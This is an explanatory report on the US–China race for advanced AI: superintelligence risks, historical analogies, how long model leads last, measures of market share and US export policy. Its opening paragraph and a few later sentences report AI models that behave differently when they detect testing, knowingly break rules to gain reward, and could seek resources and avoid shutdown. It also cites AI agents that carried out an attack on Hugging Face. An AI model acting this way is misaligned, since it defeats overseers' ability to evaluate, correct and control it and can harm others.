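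Rendall and colleagues warn that a country racing to build superintelligence might lose the race, provoke a war, or build something that no one can control. The last danger has no precedent in earlier arms races. Developers train models by rewarding behaviour they want, but many different goals can produce the same rewarded behaviour, so a model may act differently after training. Leading models can often tell when they are being tested and sometimes change their behaviour. Some have knowingly broken rules to obtain a reward. As evidence, Rendall and colleagues cite investigations of the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. An AI would be more likely to achieve almost any goal if it had more resources and nobody could switch it off, so it could become dangerous without being hostile to people.

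A race makes these problems harder to solve. It leaves less time for safety research, pulls people and money away from it, encourages secrecy, and makes rivals less willing to work together on safety. The least careful developer may decide the outcome for everyone, a problem philosophers call the unilateralist's curse. If ten laboratories could build superintelligence and nine judged it too dangerous, the tenth could still go ahead. One count in 2020 found 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries, some run by people who dismissed concerns about safety.

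Aschenbrenner argues that a merged project could spend part of its lead on safety. Rendall and colleagues reply that this assumes China would neither attack before the project finished nor resist the rules that Washington then laid down. It also assumes that the American government would use the time for safety, and they see little sign that the Trump administration cares whether superintelligence has the right goals. They add that China does not seem to be racing to superintelligence, at least in public, so an American programme might push it to start.

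Supporters can still reasonably reply that holding back is dangerous too. Katzke and Futerman imagine an American government on the verge of superintelligence that sees a 10% chance of losing control if it goes ahead. If it stops, it sees a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence, ending in either Chinese dominance or loss of control. A government that thinks those two outcomes are equally bad will choose the 10% risk, even though it is putting all of humanity at risk.

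Neither government wants the other to lose control of a superintelligence, so both have a reason to share what they learn about safety. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that stop people from using nuclear weapons without authorisation. Rendall and colleagues think similar sharing could work for AI even if wider agreements failed. But a method for controlling an AI may also make it more useful, whereas permissive action links did not make bombs more useful.

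### What the gamble is worth

A worked example shows how much these risks matter. The numbers are invented, and only the comparison between them is informative.

Suppose an American government scores outcomes from 0 to 100. It gives 100 to a controlled American superintelligence, 80 to a world in which neither the United States nor China builds one, and 20 to a war that ends the race. It gives 0 to both Chinese dominance and loss of control because, like the government Katzke and Futerman imagine, it cares only about national survival.

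If the United States races, let *w* be the chance that war breaks out first. If there is no war, let *c* be the chance that the winner loses control, whoever it is, and *p* the chance that the winner is the United States. The expected value of racing, meaning the average score weighted by probability, is

20*w* + 100 × (1 − *w*) × (1 − *c*) × *p*.

Suppose there is a 20% chance that China builds superintelligence even if the United States holds back. Holding back is then worth 80% of 80, or 64.

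| Case | US wins (*p*) | War (*w*) | Loss of control (*c*) | Value of racing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | 90% | 5% | 5% | 82 |
| Middle | 80% | 10% | 10% | 67 |
| Victory less likely | 60% | 10% | 10% | 51 |
| War more likely | 80% | 30% | 10% | 56 |
| Control less likely | 80% | 10% | 30% | 52 |
| Crash programme | 90% | 20% | 20% | 62 |

In the middle case, racing beats holding back by 67 to 64, but if any one of the three probabilities is 20 points worse, holding back scores higher. In the last row, a crash programme raises the chance of winning from 80% to 90%, but it also raises the chances of war and loss of control by 10 points each, so it scores below both the ordinary race and holding back.

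The better choice also depends on how likely China is to hold back. In the middle case, holding back is better if the chance that China goes ahead is below about one in six. In the optimistic case, racing is better even if China is certain to hold back, since racing is worth 82 and mutual restraint is worth 80.

The scores matter as much as the probabilities. If there were a one-in-four chance that victory would end American democracy, and that outcome also scored 0, the value of racing in the middle case would fall from 67 to 51. A government that thought like Compton would score loss of control far below Chinese dominance, because extinction is irreversible. If it scored loss of control at minus 1,000, racing in the middle case would be worth about minus 23. Holding back would be worth 44, allowing for a 10% chance that China would lose control if it went ahead. So a government that would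 rather lose to a rival than risk human extinction should hold back even at odds that would persuade a government concerned only with national survival to race.

### The wrong precedent

Gibbons thinks comparing AI to nuclear weapons is useful as a warning about concentrated power, but that the comparison is misdirecting policy. Gibbons notes that analysts have compared AI with at least fifty other things, including electricity and contact with extraterrestrials, but that the nuclear analogy seems to have become the most common. In February 2025 the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2".

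Some historians object that the Manhattan Project analogy is too comforting. Tooze (2026) argues in *Against historic normalization* that people turn to history in uncertain times and tend to choose stories with reassuring endings. The nuclear arms race is one of these, because governments managed it and the West won the Cold War. In a column for the Chinese outlet Caixin, *不，人工智能竞赛不是当代的“曼哈顿计划”* ("No, the AI race is not a modern Manhattan Project", 2026), Tooze says that the analogy sanitises the danger. On his account, AI is new because it came out of private companies and the commercial logic of search engines and advertising, despite its effects on world politics.

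The practical differences between building the bomb and building superintelligence matter more to a government deciding what to fund. Martin and Halina note in *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project* (2019) that by 1942 physicists had spent decades working out the principles behind the bomb, so the project mainly had to solve engineering problems, such as separating one kind of uranium from another. General intelligence, by contrast, has no settled theory. The first test bomb also made the project's success unmistakable, whereas critics of the race point out that general intelligence has no recognisable finish line.

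Part of this is now out of date. Developers now know that more compute and data usually make models more capable, so a crash programme would know what to buy for that purpose, but not what to buy to make a superintelligence controllable. Martin and Halina also doubted that anyone but a wealthy state, probably at war, would pay for a project on this scale, but private companies have since done so. Poneman (2024) wrote in *Putting the Department of Energy into AI and Vice Versa* that the main actors, know-how and investment in AI were already in the private sector, which was racing for market share. A government that started a project now would have to take over or hire an existing industry.

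Researchers would also be harder to gather than they were for the original Manhattan Project. In the 1930s, many of Europe's best physicists fled to the United States, and the war gave them a common enemy. Today's AI researchers work for competing companies in many countries, and American laboratories recruit from abroad, including from China. A secret site would have to exclude some of them, and Katzke and Futerman expect strict security to deter others. Aschenbrenner's plan for a joint venture with companies and allies meets some of these objections, but secrecy would be harder to keep as more people and partners joined.

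Chessen, a former American diplomat, and Martell, the Pentagon's first chief digital and AI officer, also warn in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) that a secret military programme would make people suspicious of all AI. They argue that the association with weapons damaged nuclear power in this way, even though by their count it has killed 11 people in the United States in 70 years. The example is suggestive, but the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl also turned people against nuclear power, and neither had anything to do with the Manhattan Project's secrecy.

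Chessen and Martell regard AGI as a general-purpose technology, with uses in so many fields that a country cannot lead by mastering one application. They recommend the Apollo programme as a model because it was public and civilian, cost a similar share of national income to the Manhattan Project and produced technology with many uses. An Apollo programme for AGI would fund education, safety research, power stations and help for small businesses that want to use AI. This is more a plan for spreading AI than for inventing superintelligence. The Apollo analogy also has the same weakness as the Manhattan Project analogy, since the moon landing was an unmistakable finish line too.

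Even if AI becomes essential to military power, the state may not need to own the laboratories. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable*, a 2024 post on the online forum LessWrong, accepts Aschenbrenner's forecasts but rejects his conclusion. Every missile and tank depends on electricity, yet no government made power generation a state secret. A foreign country that understands jet engines still can't build a B-2 bomber without the blueprints and the engineers. Governments can leave most of the supply chain open and guard only the last steps, though nuclear weapons are an exception. On this view, a general model resembles electricity, and only the military's own data, tools and plans need to be secret.

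One reader of the post replied that the last steps, building tools around a model, are the wrong ones to guard. They take few resources, as the reader's start-up had found with a few engineers. The hard steps are making the chips and training the model, and a spy who copies the weights skips both. On this view, the model resembles enriched uranium, the ingredient that is hardest to make and most important to protect.

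Which of them is right depends on how much a model can do without further work. The comparison with electricity was plausible in 2024, when models needed a lot of extra software to complete long tasks. It is less plausible if a group of AI agents can plan and carry out an attack, as OpenAI's agents did against Hugging Face. A state would then have good reason to guard the weights, but it could do so by imposing security rules on private laboratories. The weights would also be worth guarding only until a rival trained an equally good model.

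## How long does a lead in AI last?

The argument between the two camps depends largely on how soon a rival can train an equally good model. If rivals catch up within a few months, the first country to reach a given level of AI gains only a brief lead. If leaders pull steadily away, being first could bring a decisive strategic advantage. Most estimates from 2025 and 2026 put the best open-weight models, which now come mostly from China, between two and ten months behind the best American ones. The estimates vary partly because the gap differs between tasks and partly because analysts measure it in different ways.

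### Counting the months

The simplest way to measure a lead is to compare two dates. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, starts with the day a developer published a model's weights and the model's score on an index that combines many tests. He then finds the first day a publicly available model with private weights scored at least as high. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 337, on 4 November 2026. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level on 1 September, so Kimi was 64 days behind. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, because the lag grows by a day every day until the follower releases a better model.

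By the same method, Meta's Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind in 2024, R1 from the Chinese company DeepSeek was 130 days behind in January 2025, and Amazon's Ergo was 175 days behind in December 2026. Ergo is American, and some Chinese companies keep the weights of their best models private, so the lag of open-weight models shows only roughly how far behind China is.

This rise and fall produces regular headlines. Lambert (2026) notes in *Open models in perpetual catch-up* that every four to six months, a new open-weight model sets off talk that the gap has never been smaller. The chip and AI research firm SemiAnalysis found the same pattern in earlier years. According to its *Are open models catching up?*, open models closed the gap with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo only in July 2024, and DeepSeek matched GPT-4o that December. By then OpenAI had released o1, its first model trained to reason at length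 before answering.

Estimates of a lead also differ depending on whether they look back, at the age of the models a lab has just matched, or forward, to when it will match the leader. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026), gives both estimates for Kimi K3, which Moonshot announced in July 2026. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score from the research group Epoch AI, Kimi K3 fell between two OpenAI models that were four to five months old. But on its existing trend, Moonshot would match Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April, only around 23 December, eight and a half months later. Moonshot may have beaten that forecast. In October its K3.1 Pro outscored Fable 5, a close relative of Mythos Preview, though this was on Raschka's index, which tends to rate Chinese models more favorably.

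The choice of tests makes as much difference as the choice of dates. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), treats models like students sitting an exam. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

A computer finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results. CAISI then converts ability into points, with every extra 200 points tripling the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek's V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time. CAISI concluded that V4 Pro was level with a model released eight months earlier. On the tests whose results DeepSeek chose to publish, V4 Pro looked only two months behind.

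CAISI belongs to a government with a stake in the result, but it chose its tests before seeing the scores, and some were unpublished. A separate analysis on LessWrong, *How far behind are open models?*, is consistent with CAISI's result. Across 17 sets of tests, it found that open models trailed by eight to ten months on private questions and four to six months on public ones. Developers can tune their models to questions they have seen, so the longer estimates are probably more accurate.

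All these methods miss models that laboratories have not released. Anthropic's staff had access to a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. A rival that matched the model five months after the announcement would have been about six and a half months behind. The figures also leave out scale. If two countries have equally good models, the one with the chips to run ten times as many copies is stronger.

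### Kimi K3

On 16 July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot seemed to have nearly closed the gap with American labs. Its Kimi K3 model beat the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI in blind tests of web-page coding. It also ranked above Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, in a broader comparison of text answers, and cost 40% less. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) noted that American policymakers had taken comfort in estimates that their country led by six to twelve months. Fable 5, the strongest of the models K3 challenged, had been out for 37 days.

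Results on other tests were much less dramatic. Kimi K3 beat Fable 5 on 12 of the 35 tests on Moonshot's own list, which included no tests of hacking and hardly any advanced mathematics. Kimi K3 also scored below a seven-month-old OpenAI model on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems.

The gap was widest in hacking. British and American government testers had each model try to break into a simulated company network, a task with 32 steps (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17 and the best American models reached step 28.5. The testers also asked the models to build attacks on 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser. The best American models gained full control in about 20 cases on average, and Kimi K3 never did.

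In May, Amodei had put China six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). Kimi K3 did not contradict his estimate, but GLM-5.3, from another Chinese company, Z.ai, came close to doing so in September. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote for Anthropic, in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, that the model could build complete attacks by itself, as Mythos Preview had first done five months earlier. Epoch AI published its estimate in October, in Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The two findings are consistent, since Mythos Preview was six months old by then.

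Open-weight models' lag behind the frontier in hacking has shortened. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts it at six to ten months through most of 2025 and four to seven months for two 2026 models. The lag in general ability has changed less. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an average of three months in October 2025 and four months for the first part of 2026.

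### How know-how leaks

In *The AI Race Isn't Real* (2026), the law professors Arbel and Tokson argue that AI leads are short because knowledge of how to build AI is "leaky". Companies share some of it deliberately. Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. DeepSeek built smaller versions of R1 on Meta's open Llama models, and Meta reportedly set up teams to work out how DeepSeek had done it. Researchers also take what they know with them when they change employers.

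Releasing a product can reveal that an idea works, even if the developer keeps its methods secret. Researchers had long suspected that a model would do better if it used more compute to think before answering. When OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, it said little about its methods, but competitors now knew that the idea worked at scale and was worth paying for. DeepSeek released R1 four months later. Arbel and Tokson conclude that racing ahead can speed up competitors more than it leaves them behind. The o1 case shows that a leader can make its rivals' next step easier, but not that the rivals gain more than the leader does, since OpenAI kept improving its own models in those four months.

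The most disputed channel is distillation, in which a developer trains its model on a stronger model's answers. Arbel and Tokson cite Anthropic's finding that the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had run more than 16 million exchanges with its models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) offers a rough guess that distillation lets a developer match a given level of ability with several times less compute. When DeepSeek distilled its own R1 into smaller models, much of the ability transferred, though less as the student shrank. R1 answered 71.5% of a set of graduate-level science questions correctly, a student model of similar working size answered 62%, and one about 25 times smaller answered 34%. Distillation also needs surprisingly little data. About 4 billion tokens were enough to distill R1, and MiniMax may have collected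 100 billion from Claude.

In 2025 Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Epoch AI thinks copying can keep such companies close to the leaders but probably cannot put them in front. Even a company that understood a new method on the day it came out would still have to train a model with it, which might take three months.

Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro 52 days after the model it matched, so Kimi was probably well into development before there was anything to copy. The Chinese commentator 佘 (2026), in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* ("After two quiet months for Chinese models, did Kimi K3.1 Pro save face?"), argues that Moonshot's progress proves Chinese developers do more than copy, because American laboratories had tightened their defences against distillation over the summer and Moonshot improved its model anyway. This is only one model, and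 Moonshot could have trained it on answers collected earlier, but a follower that depended entirely on distillation should have slowed down.

### Leads that lasted decades

Arbel and Tokson name stealth aircraft and extreme ultraviolet lithography as technologies whose leaders have stayed ahead for decades. Extreme ultraviolet lithography uses light of a very short wavelength to print the finest patterns on chips, and a single Dutch company, ASML, supplies the machines. A rival in either field can read the published science and still fail, because the lead depends on factories, enormous investment and skills that engineers learn only by doing the work. AI methods, by contrast, spread through papers, products and job offers.

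This is right about methods, but AI also needs compute, which depends on the machines that rivals have failed to copy. According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, the United States has received 72% of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022, and China about 10%. A lead based on chips could therefore last much longer than one based on ideas. So far this advantage has not put American companies very far ahead, which suggests that ideas and efficient engineering have made up for much of the shortage. Arbel and Tokson think o1 shifted the competition toward ideas and engineering, where Chinese researchers could invent as well as follow.

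Automated research could make a lead last longer, because a company's chips would then run its AI researchers as well as its experiments. In April 2026, Epoch AI thought the gains from using a company's best AI for research were noticeable but not yet decisive. It expected them to become decisive within a few years and to widen the gap even if the difference in compute stayed the same.

### What automated research does to a lead

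AI already writes most of the code at the leading laboratories, and under intelligence recursion it would do the rest of the research too. In a simple model of this process, a rival starts three months after the leader. Each generation of AI does more of the research on the next, so each takes half as long to build as the one before: eight months, then four, two and one. The table gives the month in which each developer finishes each generation.

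| | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | Lead at the 4th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | 8 | 12 | 14 | 15 | |
| Rival, same speed | 11 | 15 | 17 | 18 | 3 months |
| Rival, 10% less time per generation | 10.2 | 13.8 | 15.6 | 16.5 | 1.5 months |
| Rival, 10% more time per generation | 11.8 | 16.2 | 18.4 | 19.5 | 4.5 months |

If the rival works at the same speed, the lead stays at three months however fast recursion makes progress, but those three months cover more generations. In month 15, the leader finishes its fourth generation just as the rival finishes its second. If every generation had taken eight months, the rival would never have been more than one generation behind.

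The lead grows or shrinks only if one side builds faster than the other. If the rival needs a fraction *d* more time than the leader, and the leader has spent *T* months building so far, the lead is 3 + *dT* months. Copying makes *d* negative, and a shortage of chips makes it positive. Recursion shortens *T*, so a rival that learns by copying has less time to catch up. At a steady eight months per generation, four generations would take 32 months, and a rival that was 10% quicker would erase the whole three-month lead. In the table, where recursion shortens the generations, the same rival erases half of it.

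A laboratory that stopped releasing its best models would stop others from distilling them, which would make *d* larger. But it would also lose the customers whose money pays for its chips, and others would still hear that something new had worked.

Estimates differ on which row is closest to reality. In July scaling01 estimated that Anthropic's score on Epoch AI's index was rising by 25 points a year and Moonshot's by about 14. At those rates the gap would widen by 11 points a year, or about five months of Anthropic's progress, as in the last row. But by Raschka's count Moonshot was 95 days behind when it published Kimi K3's weights and 64 days behind with its next flagship, which fits the third row better. Both trends rest on a few releases, so they could change quickly.

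New generations of models may also be arriving faster. Epoch AI found that open-weight models trailed by about eight points on its index in early 2026. OpenAI took eight and a half months to make a similar gain between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, while Anthropic gained eight points between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2 in about ten weeks. The margin of error on a single score can be several points, and two pairs of models from different companies are thin evidence of a general speed-up. If the speed-up is real, though, a constant lag in months would mean a growing gap in ability.

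The weakest assumption in the model is that each generation takes half as long as the last. Arbel and Tokson expect diminishing returns, because each step up in ability has so far required multiplying compute, and because hardware and electricity will become the limits. If no generation could take less than two months, a three-month lead would never be worth more than two generations. If each took longer than the one before, the lead would be worth fewer and fewer generations. They add that rivals would soon catch up once their own systems began to improve themselves. That follows if the leader has slowed down by then, but a rival that went through the same steps at the same speed three months later would still finish three months behind.

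### Where being first matters

Jason Furman, an economist at Harvard, takes a middle position. In *Who'll win AI race?*, an interview with Sweet (2026), he said the race had no finish line and compared the best models to cars that can do 300, 400 and then 500 miles an hour. The top speed matters to racing drivers, but everyone else does as well with 100. He thought the very best model matters for cybersecurity, military espionage and some cutting-edge research, where second best may not work at all, while a growing share of users can manage with much less. He also expected the United States and China to keep copying each other.

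The measurements partly support him. Chinese models are closest in everyday coding, where a slightly weaker and cheaper model is good enough, and furthest behind in hacking, where he thinks being first matters. Even a five-month lead in hacking has practical value, because defenders can use it. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected defenders first, and they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software before GLM-5.3 made similar abilities available to anyone.

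But the exceptions in Furman's argument are large. AI research is itself cutting-edge research, so if the best model helps its owner build a better one, being first matters in the one field that advances all the others. Furman's comparison to a car doesn't cover this possibility, because a fast car doesn't help design a faster one.

### Sacks's argument, a year later

In August 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's special adviser for AI and cryptocurrency, wrote that the "Doomer narratives were wrong" (the full post is in Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct*). He said people who feared a rapid take-off had predicted that the leading model would improve itself and leave the others far behind. Instead, he wrote, the leading models were getting similar scores, companies kept overtaking one another, and each model was developing its own specialities. He thought a balance among five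 strong American companies was the best outcome because no one would hold all the power, though he added that "this could change".

The clustering has continued, at least among models the public can use. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reported that in October 2026 Google's Gemini 4 Argon tied Fable 5.1 on Epoch AI's index, and models from Anthropic and OpenAI shared first place. The cluster now includes a Chinese company's model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 55 on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Only Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher, with 58, and three leading American models scored 53 (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*).

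Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* quotes Sacks calling the Chinese model's results "concerning" and warning that restrictions on data centres and model releases were "how you lose the AI race". This is hard to reconcile with his earlier argument that followers can close a gap within months. If that is right, an American company that fell behind could also catch up, and losing the lead for a while would do little harm, so his alarm makes more sense if a lead can last.

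His claim that no take-off had happened was fair in 2025, and no company has pulled far ahead of the others since. But it is a weaker guide to the future, because AI did much less of the research in 2025. In the table above, a rival at the same speed is never more than one generation behind until month 14, so an observer in month 10 would see two close competitors and might conclude that nothing unusual was under way. Part of his reasoning was that models could not set their own objectives and needed constant prompting and checking, which is now hard to reconcile with the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026.

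## What is market share in AI, and who holds it?

If rivals keep matching the best models within months, a country may gain more from having the most customers than from briefly having the best model. But market share is harder to measure in AI than in cars, which each have one brand and one price. An AI request uses several layers of the AI stack, which may belong to companies in different countries, and analysts can measure market share in tokens, dollars or users. The United States leads on some of these measures and China on others.

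### Chips and data centres

Installed compute is the total processing power of the AI chips that a country's companies own. Analysts usually express it in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would do the same work. Colin Kahl, a former senior Pentagon official, estimated in *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026) that American firms controlled roughly 70% of the world's AI compute and Chinese firms around 10%. According to Epoch AI, five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Including smaller American owners would raise the national share. MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026), a bank's research note, puts the American share at 75% and China's at 15%.

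These figures assign chips to their owner's country, so an American company's data centre in Malaysia counts as American. Epoch AI also leaves smuggled chips out of its estimates for China, which understates China's share.

Counting by location gives a similar American lead. *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* (2026) measures data centres by the electrical power they can draw, and finds that the United States had 67% of identified AI capacity in 2024. Under the plans that companies have disclosed, the American share would reach 73% in 2030 and China's would be about 5%. China's share is probably underestimated, because Chinese companies may disclose less about their plans.

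Owning compute is also different from using it to serve customers. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their compute from cloud companies, while Google rents out much of its own or uses it for other products. Its researchers think most AI compute probably doesn't go to the most advanced models. A country could therefore hold most of the world's chips but use many of them for other tasks, such as ranking videos and choosing advertisements.

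Chip sales measure what companies bought in a given period, while installed compute also includes chips they bought earlier. MUFG estimates that Nvidia has more than 80% of the market for AI chips. Measuring sales in dollars exaggerates the lead of a company that can charge high prices, and it counts chips made in Taiwan toward the US share.

Cloud capacity, the compute that companies rent to others, is harder to measure separately because these companies also use some of their compute themselves. American clouds also host open-weight models, and when one runs a Chinese model, it raises both the American share of the cloud market and the Chinese share of model use.

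### Tokens and spending

Much of the public evidence on tokens comes from OpenRouter, a platform that lets developers use models from dozens of labs through one connection. OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026) covers 3.13 quadrillion tokens that the platform processed between December 2025 and November 2026, 25 times as many as in the year before. Open-weight models handled 31% of the platform's tokens in the first week of December 2025 and 78% in the week of 23 November 2026.

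Seven of the ten most-used open-weight developers are in China, and together they accounted for 83% of open-weight tokens over the year and 87% in the last eight weeks, according to 凤凰网's *OpenRouter年度报告* (2026) ("OpenRouter annual report"). Multiplying 78% by 87% suggests that Chinese open-weight models handled about two-thirds of all tokens on the platform by late November.

China's lead looks larger in figures that count only the top models. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) reported that in the week to 22 November, the six Chinese models in the platform's top nine processed 111 trillion tokens and the three American ones 19 trillion. That gives China 85% of the top nine's traffic. But the whole platform processed 210 trillion tokens that week, so models outside the top nine, from both countries, handled 38% of the total.

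OpenRouter is also a small and unusual part of the market. According to Yicai Global, OpenRouter's data exclude model developers' own services, the big cloud platforms, consumer apps and models that companies run on their own machines, so ChatGPT users aren't counted. Developers who choose a platform for comparing models are probably more willing than most to use cheap ones.

Even complete token counts would be a poor guide to how much useful work each country's models do. Models split text into tokens differently, and a wordy model uses more tokens than a concise one for the same answer. AI agents carry out tasks in many steps, and at each step they send earlier instructions, files and results back to the model. In October the average agent request on OpenRouter contained 86,200 tokens, compared with about 3,500 for one from an account that behaved like a person. Providers store, or cache,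 much of this repeated text and charge little for it. On average, a token of new input costs nearly 8 times as much as a cached one, and a token that the model writes costs 28 times as much.

Models with private weights, most of them American, processed only 22% of the tokens on OpenRouter but accounted for nearly three-quarters of the spending, so their average token cost about ten times as much as an open-weight one. Even among open-weight models, DeepSeek had 46% of the tokens but only 31% of the spending.

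Two countries can each lead at the same time by different measures. Suppose customers in one country use 100 billion tokens a month. Chinese models process 80 billion at $0.05 per million, and American models process 20 billion at $0.50 per million. These figures are invented, but they match the tenfold price gap and OpenRouter's average price of $0.14 per million in late November. Customers pay $4,000 for Chinese models and $10,000 for American ones. Suppose also that American cloud companies run half of the Chinese models' tokens and keep the $2,000 they earn, because the weights are free, and that every data centre uses American chips.

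| Measure | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens, by the model's developer | 20% | 80% |
| Spending, by the model's developer | 71% | 29% |
| Spending, by the company that runs the model | 86% | 14% |
| Chips in use, by designer | 100% | 0% |

If customers then move 5 billion tokens from American to Chinese models, the American share of tokens falls from 20% to 15%. Spending on American models falls by a quarter, to $7,500, while spending on Chinese models rises by only $250. A country that sells more expensive models can therefore lose much more revenue than its rival gains.

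Spending also misses some AI use. Companies that run open-weight models on their own computers don't appear in sales figures, no matter how heavily they use those models. And a price cut that doubles use may leave revenue unchanged.

### Users, downloads and adapted models

Active users are a count of people, regardless of how much they use AI. A programmer who leaves agents working overnight counts the same as a student who asks one question a week. Companies choose their own definitions, with some counting weekly users and others monthly users, and their totals may miss people who use AI inside another product, such as a bank's helpline. Worldwide totals also partly reflect the size of each company's home market, because OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their services in China.

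Downloads are the usual measure of market share for open-weight models. Alibaba's Qwen has passed one billion downloads and replaced Meta's Llama as the most downloaded open family, according to Fortune (2026). But downloads are an imprecise measure of use, because a developer may download a model many times while testing it, or download it once and serve a million customers. China's lead in total downloads is small, with Chinese models at 17.1% and American ones at 15.8%, according to *Chinese LLMs Surge Ahead* on BestHub, a site for software developers.

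Developers often adapt open-weight models by training them further on their own data, and counting the adapted models shows which originals people are building on. According to BestHub, Stanford researchers found that 63% of newly adapted models in September 2025 were based on Chinese models. BestHub also reports more than 200,000 models derived from Qwen, though many of them may have few users or none. These figures are second-hand and over a year old, but they fit the rise in Chinese open-weight use on OpenRouter.

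The United States and China compete for customers mainly in third countries, where figures are scarcest. Worldwide download and token counts do not show which country's models businesses in Brazil or Indonesia rely on. Data-centre plans offer an indirect clue. *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* projects that ten countries will hold 93% of the world's AI capacity in 2030. Most other countries will probably have to rent compute from abroad, which favours American cloud companies, or run smaller models on modest hardware, which favours Chinese open-weight developers.

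### The American AI Exports Program

Washington's main attempt to win those customers is the American AI Exports Program, which Trump created by executive order in July 2025. It invites companies to form consortia that bid together and offer full-stack packages, which must cover hardware, data, models, cybersecurity and applications. Companies from allied countries can join an American-led consortium, according to the Washington Examiner's *America has a plan to win the AI export race*.

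The programme has two tracks. A pre-set consortium prepares its package in advance, and American officials add it to a "menu" from which foreign buyers can choose individual layers. An on-demand consortium forms for a particular deal and supplies only the layers needed.

The US AI exports program took more than a year to produce its first packages. Axios' *Trump's AI exports program moves to the next phase* (2026) described delays and some confusion before applications opened on 1 April 2026. Companies had submitted 78 applications by the deadline at the end of June, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). David Fogel, a Commerce Department official, said that was three times what the department had expected, according to the news agency IANS's *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (2026).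 Officials also worried that they had too few staff.

The department chose the first 33 consortia on 16 November (Stan, 2026, *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*). Salesforce, a business-software company, leads one of them. It offers its own cloud software on American infrastructure, with AI agents that run on its own and other companies' models. The chosen consortia get priority help from American diplomats, faster export reviews and priority referrals for federal finance. On-demand applications were due to open on 30 November.

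Selection lets a consortium offer its package through the programme but doesn't guarantee a buyer. As of early December there was no public sign that any of the 33 consortia had sold its package, though they had had less than three weeks to do so. The first project that officials marketed under the programme was an AI data centre in South Korea. Just Security's *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* (2026) argues from this example that the government may be taking credit for deals that companies would have made anyway, since South Korea is a close ally whose companies already buy American technology. The essay recommends concentrating on countries that might otherwise adopt Chinese systems, and criticises the department's call for proposals for naming no priority markets.

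The largest recent announcement came outside the programme. On 23 November the Commerce Department agreed to authorise exports of up to 300,000 advanced chips to Qatar through 2028 (U.S. Department of Commerce, *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar*, 2026). Up to 100,000 are for Qatar's national AI company and up to 200,000 are for data centres that American companies operate there. These are limits on future exports, so they do not show how many chips Qatar will buy.

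Many governments want American technology without depending on Washington. France chose to store national health data on Microsoft's cloud, but critics feared American authorities could gain access to it, and after years of argument France moved to a domestic supplier. Just Security warns that a package with the US government's name on it will increase these worries. In a 2026 commentary, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, suggests confidential computing as a partial answer. This technique processes data in a protected part of a chip that the cloud operator can't read. CNAS proposes that the programme help cover its extra cost for sensitive uses such as health and defence.

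American export controls work against the programme in some of the same markets. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule that took effect on 19 November, requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because buyers might divert them. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if they report certain information. The rule therefore makes it easier for an American cloud company than for an Indonesian one to build a data centre in Jakarta. That may raise the American share of compute, but it gives Indonesia another reason to worry about dependence.

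### What China exports

China has fewer advanced chips to sell because American controls and its own manufacturing limits restrict its supply. Just Security expects it to combine the chips it can spare with telecoms equipment, other infrastructure and state support, and compares this to 5G, where many developing countries built Chinese equipment into their networks. *An AI Exports Program Without a Map*, from the newsletter consensusdrift, argues that state-backed loans and steady diplomacy give Chinese firms the greatest advantage where capital is scarce. A country that can't afford a data centre may care more about the loan than the quality of the model.

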